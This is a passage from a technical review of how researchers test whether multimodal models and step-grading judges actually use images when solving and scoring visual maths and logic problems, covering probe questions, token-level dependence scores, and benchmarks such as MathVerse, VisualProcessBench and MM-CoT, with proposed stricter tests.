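*Look Light, Think Heavy* does this with two kinds of sub-question, called probes. In one example, a MathVerse geometry problem asks for a length y. The visual probe asks how the two triangles with y as a side are related (they are similar). The textual probe asks the model to solve (12 − 8)/y = y/8, which gives y = 4√2. The textual probe is an image-derived step, but the question already states everything the model needs from the image.

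OpenAI's o4-mini wrote three probes of each kind for each maths problem from MathVerse and each logic puzzle from PuzzleVQA. GPT-4.1 then checked whether each probe had a single correct answer, was a necessary step and was of the right type. The prompt printed for checking textual probes requires that the question can't be answered without the image, which would reject the questions it should accept. The researchers probably copied this requirement from the visual prompt by mistake.

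They also checked 400 probes by hand and found 93.0% of the maths probes and 88.5% of the logic probes valid. One published puzzle example shows how a probe can go wrong. It has three groups of numbers, (?, 1, 5), (2, 3, 6) and (8, 4, 32), in which the first two numbers multiply to give the third. The visual probe asks which two numbers the solver should refer to when finding the missing one, and the expected answer is 2 and 8, the numbers in the same position in the other groups. A solver could just as reasonably name 1 and 5, which the calculation uses.

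On average, models scored about 20 points lower on the visual probes than on the textual ones. Invalid probes could account for some of this gap, because the two validity figures are for maths and logic probes, not for visual and textual ones. In the extreme case, if half of the checked probes were visual and all the invalid ones were among them, 14% of the visual maths probes and 23% of the visual logic probes would be invalid.

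Across models, scores on the visual probes also correlated more strongly with accuracy on the full maths problems (0.836) than scores on the textual probes did (0.703). The study covers only 22 models, so a difference of this size could be chance, but the visual probes had the higher correlation on the logic puzzles too.

A model can get a visual probe wrong even if it perceived the image correctly. When the researchers sorted the errors in full solutions, they attributed more than 80% of those on the logic puzzles to visual reasoning, meaning that the model perceived the picture correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A probe about similar triangles also requires both perception and reasoning, because the solver has to find the triangles and then compare them.

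A right answer also doesn't prove that the model used the image. GPT-4.1 judged from a visual probe's wording whether it needed the image, without trying to answer it with the image removed. A model that can do school geometry could easily guess "similar" without the figure. Running the visual probes with and without the image, with the earlier steps supplied, would measure the visual dependence defined above.

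### Dependence word by word

Several research groups measure dependence on a much finer scale. A model writes its solution one token at a time and assigns a probability to each. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Within the Mind*, keep the text written so far and compare the probability of the next token with the original image and with an altered one:

S(t) = log P(token t | question, earlier tokens, image) − log P(token t | question, earlier tokens, altered image)

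In step 2 of the parallel-lines solution, if the word "same" has a probability of 95% with the original diagram and 50% with the altered one, its score is log(0.95/0.50), or 0.64 with natural logarithms. In step 4, the number 130 follows from the text before it, so its two probabilities are about equal and its score is near zero.

Liu, Yang and colleagues calculated these scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MATH-Vision, a benchmark of maths problems with figures. Only a small share of tokens were strongly sensitive to the image. Solutions that relied more on the image were more accurate, although this doesn't show that the reliance caused the accuracy.

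In other studies, too, few tokens depend on the image. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the number of tokens falls exponentially as dependence on the image rises. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), about 5% of the tokens counted as visually grounded on one benchmark and 1% on another. The share depends on the threshold researchers choose, so these percentages aren't directly comparable.

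*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) tests a measure of how much each word depends on the image, using solutions to MathVerse's Vision-dominant problems. GPT-5 marked the words that nobody could infer without the image, and these scored clearly higher on average than the rest, which is evidence that the scores track visual information. In a separate test on image captions, true words also scored higher than invented ones.

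However, the share of steps that need the image can be much larger than the share of tokens that do. The four-step solution contains about 50 words and numbers, and only two of them, "between" and "same" in step 2, need the diagram. That is 4% of the words but 25% of the steps. Most words in a sentence follow from grammar or from what the writer has already said, so token scores would be sparse even in a solution where every step took something new from the image.

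Token scores measure how much the image influenced a word, not whether the word is correct. Suppose a model misreads the diagram and writes that the angles are in corresponding positions. If "corresponding" had a probability of 90% with the original diagram and 50% with the altered one, it would get a high score even though the step is false. The score for a step therefore has to combine token scores with a check of whether the step is true.

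The way the image is altered can also affect the score. A blurred diagram may still show roughly where the angles are, which would lower the score, while a distorted one may suggest the wrong position and raise it. Withholding the image avoids this problem, but some models then refuse to answer or invent a picture.

### Using the image less or needing it less

Many studies find that models pay less attention to the image as a solution gets longer, but they disagree about whether this is a fault. *Look Light, Think Heavy* divided solutions into ten equal-length parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model questioned or re-examined what it saw, and where it questioned its own reasoning. Doubts about the reasoning were most common in the middle, while references to the image became steadily rarer. The researchers consider this decline a weakness. Tian and colleagues found a similar decline in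 their agents and concluded that the images had become redundant.

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) supports the second view. Attention to the image peaked as the models began generating text and then fell quickly. Discarding image tokens during generation, up to 59% of all input tokens, reduced accuracy very little, and on video benchmarks up to 65% could be discarded with no loss. This doesn't quite show that the later steps needed only the written text, because a model computes its internal representation of the earlier words while it still has the image, and that representation may hold visual information missing from the text. Restarting the model from the text alone would be a stricter test.

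In other tasks, the decline looks more like a real failure. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* measured how much the tokens in responses about photographs depended on the image. The average fell from 0.39 in the first half to 0.07 in the second for LLaVA, and from 1.13 to 0.41 for Shikra. If these responses were captions, as in the paper's other tests on the same photographs, the last sentence should depend on the picture about as much as the first. The paper concludes that the models rely increasingly on what usually comes next in such a text.

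*Look Light, Think Heavy* also covered important parts of the images with a mosaic. The models then expressed more doubt about what they saw and about their reasoning, but still rarely declined to answer. A model can therefore write that it should look again without letting the result affect its answer.

A model can stop using the image after step 2 of the parallel-lines problem without error, but doing so would be a mistake in a problem where a later step needs a new measurement. A curve of falling attention can't distinguish these cases unless someone has worked out which steps need the image.

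### Choosing between complete chains

*MM-CoT* has models judge reasoning that someone else has written. Each item has an image or a video and several chains of three events, A → B → C. In the correct chain, A and B fit what is shown, and C follows from them. Every wrong chain either contradicts what is shown or implausibly connects things that do appear, for instance by reversing cause and effect.

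This makes it harder to earn credit for sensible prose. A model has to check the objects to rule out a coherent story about a different scene, and the logic to rule out a story that reverses cause and effect. In terms of the three types of step, A and B are read from the image, and C is mostly image-derived, since anyone who accepts A and B can judge whether C is plausible.

The benchmark has about 5,600 images and 2,100 videos. On the easier image questions, people chose the correct chain 87.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 (the best model) and 63.6% for GPT-5. On questions that required more inference, people fell to 79.8%, Claude Sonnet 4 to 47.8%, and GPT-5 to 44.6%.

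The researchers repeated the test without the images on four models, including these two. Accuracy on the easier questions fell to between 11.6 and 17.3%. The researchers take this as proof that the wording offers no shortcut, but the scores are too low to show that, because choosing at random among the four chains in each image question would score 25%. If at least one of the wrong chains is illogical, a solver could reject it without the image and guess among the rest, which should score 33% or more.

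Refusals might explain the low scores, as they did for GPT-4V on MMStar. But they don't explain why people scored only 24.7% without the images, since people should be able to spot a faulty chain of cause and effect by reading it. Two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, scored about 6% even with the images, which suggests problems with answer formats or scoring. The drop of roughly 45 to 51 points therefore overstates how much the models gained from seeing the images. Compared with chance, GPT-5's gain is about 39 points.

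The researchers had GPT-4o write the chains from a caption and a written description of the scene, not from the picture, which also limits how much the chains depend on the image. A solver given only that text could probably identify the correct chain.

Every wrong chain has a label for its fault, so the benchmark could report separately how often a model chooses a chain with a visual error and how often it chooses one with a logical error. The main results give only the overall share of correct choices. Even separate figures wouldn't show which event in the chain the model misjudged, or whether it would have made the same mistake in its own solution.

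### Reporting image-reading steps separately

Some benchmarks, such as Jiang and colleagues' MME-CoT, already separate statements about the image from other steps. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses a judge to label each sentence of a solution as perception or reasoning, and checks only the perception sentences against the image.

Scoring the reasoning separately can reveal a problem that isn't visible in a good overall result. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) uses pairs of images with several differences between them. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting differences but only 58.3% for how faithful its reasoning was to them. The paper interprets the second score to mean that nearly 42% of the model's reasoning steps weren't fully grounded in the images.

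But sorting sentences by what they describe doesn't show whether they need the image. "Angles 1 and 2 lie on the same side of c" describes the diagram, so it counts as perception even in the Text-dominant version, where a model can copy it from the question, and even when the model repeats it three steps later. The label has to take into account everything the solver already has in words, as Tian and colleagues' labels did.

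Checking objects is also too narrow. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) scores each step by whether the objects it mentions exist and where they are in the image, then averages the scores. A solution that misreads the positions of the angles could easily pass this check, because the three lines and both angles are all in the diagram and the error is in the relation between them.

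A benchmark could combine the strengths of these methods as follows:

1. Annotators divide a reference solution into steps and label each one for the exact version of the question that models will receive.
2. They turn every image-reading step into a question and supply the earlier steps as text. Several strong models answer it with the image and without it.
3. The same models answer questions about the image-derived steps as a control. If their accuracy falls without the image, an earlier step has probably left out something the solver needs.
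4. The benchmark reports accuracy on image-reading steps next to the blind accuracy on the same steps, and keeps both apart from the scores for theorems and calculations.

Zhang and colleagues already have much of the information for the first task, because their annotators sorted the text of every MathVerse problem. The Text-lite version deletes descriptive information, so a step that states any of it usually depends on the diagram. With one such step in each of the 788 test problems, an accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, small enough to compare most models.

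When an item has several image-reading steps, a model's average accuracy on those steps can still overstate how often it gets them all right. A model that gets each of three independent readings right 80% of the time gets all three right only 51% of the time. The share of items with every reading correct is therefore worth reporting too.

Asking models about reference steps doesn't grade the solutions they write themselves. A model's own solution may take a different route or use an observation without stating it, so a labelling model would have to work out again which steps need the image. Asking models to write down every observation would make this easier, but could change how well they solve the problem.

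Designers can make more steps depend on the image by choosing tasks that require the solver to look at it repeatedly. In a maze, for example, the earlier steps tell the solver only where they are, so each new turn requires another look. A route with five turns then has five steps that need the image, unless the model first transcribes the whole maze and works from the transcription.

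## Whether the judge of the steps looks at the image

A step judge, the model that marks each step right or wrong, can ignore the image just as the solver can. The misread solution to the parallel-lines problem gets the positions of the angles wrong, but every later step follows correctly from those positions. The wrong positions are also consistent with the question's text, so a judge that checks the steps only against the text and each other will mark them all correct.

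MathVerse also gives its judge, GPT-4V, the correct answer, which can substitute for the diagram. For example, if the answer is that angle 2 is 130 degrees, the judge can work out without looking at the diagram that the angles aren't in corresponding positions. But knowing the answer doesn't help the judge catch false observations that leave the answer unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4V misread function graphs, so they gave it written annotations of the graphs. Function problems make up only a fifth of MathVerse. There is little reason to trust GPT-4V's reading of the geometry diagrams either, because it lost a lot of accuracy at solving problems when only the diagram showed a figure's layout.

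### A benchmark for step judges

*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualProcessBench to test the judges. It has 2,866 solutions, written by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to questions from MMMU, MATH-Vision, MathVerse, DynaMath and WeMath. MathVerse supplies the most solutions, 1,026, which the results table lists under its Vision-only version.

Thirteen people labelled the 26,950 steps in three days, and they could see the image, the question and the correct answer. Each person labelled about 690 steps per day, or one every 40 seconds or so in an eight-hour day. The researchers reviewed about a tenth of the solutions and sent back batches that contained errors. The annotators marked 16,585 steps as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral. Neutral steps, which contain no reasoning or add nothing new, don't count.

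A judge has to mark every step, not just find the first error. Its score is the average of two F1 values, one for correct steps and one for incorrect steps. A judge that called every step correct would therefore score only 41, despite being right 68% of the time. Guessing in proportion to the labels would score 50.

GPT-4o scored 60.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 62.3, while most open models were close to 50. InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones, because it rarely called a step incorrect. Wang, Gao and colleagues also trained a judge, VisualPRM, which is a process reward model, meaning it is trained to score each step of a solution. It scored 62.0.

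None of these scores shows whether a judge looked at the image, because a judge could earn much of its score by catching bad arithmetic. VisualPRM's training labels don't measure whether a step matches the image either. To label a step, the researchers had a model continue the solution from that point 16 times and counted the step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. A model that has misread the positions of the angles may notice the mistake in one of the 16 continuations, and the misreading is then labeled "correct". On a question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. But a stricter threshold made VisualPRM worse.

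VisualPRM is still useful for choosing between solutions. When it picked the best of eight, InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on Vision-only MathVerse rose from 22.8% to 35.8%. But at least part of what VisualPRM has learned doesn't depend on images, because it also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, from 75.5% to 81.6% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems without images.

### Items chosen because step scores help

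To choose items for *VILBENCH*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) had six open models judge 16 solutions to each question, once using the scores of all the steps and once using only the last step's score. They ranked the questions by how much better using all the scores was at picking a correct solution, and used this ranking to choose 600 items from MMStar, MathVista, MathVerse, MMMU-Pro and RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. An item can rank high even if none of its steps requires the image.

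The selection may also have favoured items where scoring all the steps happened to help by chance. GPT-4o wrote the candidate solutions in the researchers' tests. On the finished benchmark, scoring all the steps beat scoring only the last step by 3.0 points for GPT-4o's solutions, but by 0.0 to 0.9 points for solutions from three other solvers.

On MathVerse, having judges choose among GPT-4o's solutions by their step scores raised its accuracy from 58.9% to 62.0% on problems that rely mainly on text, but lowered it from 51.0% to 48.9% on problems that rely mainly on the image. Tu and colleagues conclude that the judges are better at criticising text. The baseline is GPT-4o's single most likely solution, which may be better than a random candidate, so the judges didn't necessarily choose worse than chance on the image problems. Still, we would expect this contrast between the two kinds of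 problem if the judges relied mostly on the text.

### Checking what a solution claims to see

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, try to separate misreading from bad reasoning with a method they call explicit visual premise verification. It works as follows:

1. For each step, the solver states the fact from the image that the step relies on, such as "AB is perpendicular to CD", or states that there is none.
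2. A second model, the extractor, reads the image and the question without seeing the solution. It lists numbers, relations and the structure of the figure, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each.
3. A matching procedure compares each of the solver's claims with this list and gives it a support score p between 0 and 1. A number counts as supported if it is within 15% of the extractor's value. A claim with no match gets 0, and one that doesn't fit the categories gets 0.5.
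4. The geometric mean of the support scores is the reliability r of the whole solution.

The judge gives each step a reward between −1 and 1. If the step relies on the image, the method multiplies this reward by

α = σ(10(r − 0.5))

where σ is the same function as in item response theory. Suppose a solution makes two visual claims, each with a support of 0.9. Then r is 0.9 and α is 0.98, so a reward of 0.8 barely changes. If one of the claims has no match, r falls to about 0.001 and α to 0.007, which reduces the reward to almost nothing. This happens to every step that relies on the image, including the one whose claim was supported.

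The check is also too coarse to catch a solver that misreads 50 degrees as 55. The extractor's list of relations includes "parallel", "perpendicular" and "equal", but nothing like "on the same side of", so the decisive claim in the parallel-lines problem would probably get the neutral 0.5 whether it was true or false.

The table shows scores on VisualProcessBench for four general models as judges, alone and with the method.

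| Judge | Alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 |

A judge that Wang, Guan and colleagues trained for the method scored 67.5, compared with VisualPRM's 62.0.

These gains probably come from the extractor's list, which the judges also received as text. The multiplication by α can't explain them, because a step counts as correct if its reward is above zero, and α is always positive. Qwen3-VL-235B gained the most, even though the extractor is a much smaller model trained on lists that Qwen3-VL-235B wrote. The comparison isn't exact, because the large model had the correct solutions when it wrote those lists. Still, it could probably identify many of these facts in the image but didn't use them as a judge until it received them as text.

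The factor α can matter when a judge chooses between whole solutions, because it changes their total scores. When choosing from eight solutions, the new judge was 1.0 to 4.2 points more accurate than VisualPRM on average across six benchmarks, depending on the solver. (These averages are recalculated because the ones printed in the paper don't match the individual scores.) On Vision-only MathVerse, where the method should help most, the new judge was more than six points behind VisualPRM for two of the three solvers. The VisualPRM results are the same as in the original VisualPRM paper, whose solvers didn't have to list visual claims, so the two judges were probably choosing from different solutions.

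### Taking the image away from the judge

Wang, Guan and colleagues also tested their own judge on VisualProcessBench without the image, without the written facts, and without either.

| | With written facts | Without written facts |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Without the image | 54.9 | 48.2 |

This judge clearly uses the image, which adds 12.6 points when it has the facts and 15.9 when it doesn't. The facts add only 3.4 points when the judge has the image. (Another run with the image but no facts scored 62.1, which would make that 5.4.)

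The benefit of the image may be smaller than it looks. With neither the image nor the facts, the judge scored 48.2, slightly worse than guessing, even though arithmetic errors can be found without a picture. So the judge seems to work badly when part of its usual input is missing. In the MathVerse solutions, removing the image also removes the question. Without the image or facts, the MathVerse score fell by 24.3 points, compared with 14 to 15 on the other three maths sets. But the score fell just as far on MMMU, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation.

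Other studies found that judges of whole answers depend much less on the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. A small drop could mean that the judge ignores the image or that the text is enough to decide. On the first benchmark, the better answer was also the more informative one in about two thirds of the pairs.

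When the more informative answer was the wrong one, the judges' accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park that the photo doesn't show. The model recognises this when asked directly, but as a judge it picks an answer with an invented name.

Training can also lead a judge to rely on the text instead of the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on pairs of answers with images. On test data similar to the training data, removing the images lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points on average. On unfamiliar data, the models were 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Giving more weight in training to pairs that the text-only model couldn't solve raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%. This method applies the idea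 of a blind filter to the judge's training data.

### Giving the judge a different image

An unchanged score is harder to justify when the judge is given the wrong image. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had models rate answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black or unrelated one. They measured the drop in score as a share of the largest drop possible. For GPT-5.1 this was 19% with a black image and 30% with an unrelated one, which would lower a rating of 8 to 6.7 and 5.9. For Gemini 3 Pro it was 91% and 96%, which would lower the same rating to below 2. A judge that still approves an image description when shown a black image resembles the solvers that describe images they never received.

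An unrelated picture is easy to notice, but a misread diagram usually differs from the true one in a single detail. To test this more closely, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, insert a false visual statement into a correct solution and then edit the image to make the statement true. The text stays the same, so a judge that looks at the image should change its verdict. Their first measure is how often the verdict changes after this edit, minus how often it changes after a harmless re-encoding of the image. The second is how often the judge rates the correct solution above the false one on the original image. On this second measure, a judge that ignores the image should score at most 0.50 if both versions are equally plausible as text.

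| Judge | Follows the edit | Detects the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |

These are averages over four datasets with 16 to 104 items each. VisualPRM does well on both measures, despite its indirect training labels. On the two larger datasets, the median of the nine judges followed only about 54% of the edits to details that it could otherwise read.

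Khanbayov and Kurban warn against using the first measure alone. On questions about US state capitals, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every false statement but never changed its verdict after an edit. One reason is that a verdict changes only when the underlying score crosses a threshold. Good results on both measures also don't guarantee that a judge will choose good solutions. When the judges had to pick the best of several solutions to questions about charts, VisualPRM picked a visually wrong one 42% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

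### The test for single steps

Most of these studies score whole answers, and the one that scores steps reports a single figure for all steps. A judge could therefore be very good at finding bad arithmetic but poor at finding misread diagrams, and its score would not show the difference.

Part of the work for a finer test is already done. Wang, Guan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the incorrect steps in VisualProcessBench by cause, such as misreading the image, faulty logic or miscalculation, and people checked a subset of the labels. Misreading the image was the most common cause. Comparing these labels with the judges' marks would show which errors each judge misses. Khanbayov and Kurban also insert a logical error into a separate copy of each solution, but use it only as a reference.

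A stricter test would combine their image edits with the three types of step. For example, one could take the correct solution to the Text-lite version of the parallel-lines problem and redraw the diagram to put the angles in corresponding positions. The judge marks each step assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Step | Original diagram | Edited diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Given facts | correct | correct |
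| 2. The angles are on the same side | correct | incorrect |
| 3. Rule for such angles | correct | correct |
| 4. 180 − 50 = 130 | correct | correct |

A judge that looks at the diagram should change only its mark for step 2. A judge that ignores the diagram will change nothing, and one that reacts to any change in the picture may change other marks too. We could measure how often that happens by making a harmless edit, such as thickening the lines. The judge must not receive the correct answer, because it could use it to work out the right mark for step 2. With 500 image-reading steps, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

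### A written description or a closer look

Giving the judge a description turns a visual check into a comparison of two texts, which seems to be easier for models. It also adds little work, because one description serves every solution to the same item. But the judge also receives any mistakes in the description. When Wang, Guan and colleagues scrambled the extracted facts, their judge scored 59.8, below the 62.1 it scored with no facts. People who checked the extractor's lists for 534 items found that the image supported 82% of the facts, but only 74% of the relations, which geometry depends on most. A wrong relation can affect the marks of every solution to that item.

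A description can also be correct but incomplete. As with the flowchart captions, the writer can't know which details a solution will mention. In explicit visual premise verification, a true observation gets no support if the extractor left it out.

The alternative is to make the judge look at the image. In *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), the judge first describes the image, then lists the claims in each answer and checks them against that description. Without any training, this raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on comparisons of edited images, but only from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning tasks. With 500 comparisons of each kind, the second gain could be due to chance. Zou and colleagues have the judge correct the candidate answers against the image and then compare them with its corrected version, which improved performance by up to 9.8%.

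Both of these judges have access to the answers' claims before they describe the image, so they can focus on the relevant details. But this may also lead them to report what an answer describes even when it isn't in the image. The extractor of Wang, Guan and colleagues avoids this risk because it never sees the solution, but it also misses details that only the solution would have shown to be relevant.

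The case for a written description is stronger when a benchmark has a fixed set of items, because people can write each description once and check it. The Text-dominant version of MathVerse already contains most of the description, so a judge of Vision-only solutions could get that text as well as the image. Annotators would first have to add some missing details, such as the position of point D in the circle problem.

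The judge would still need the image to confirm true observations that no annotator wrote down. Maps have far more of these than geometry diagrams, so a description of a map can cover the readings the question requires, but the judge has to check any others against the image.
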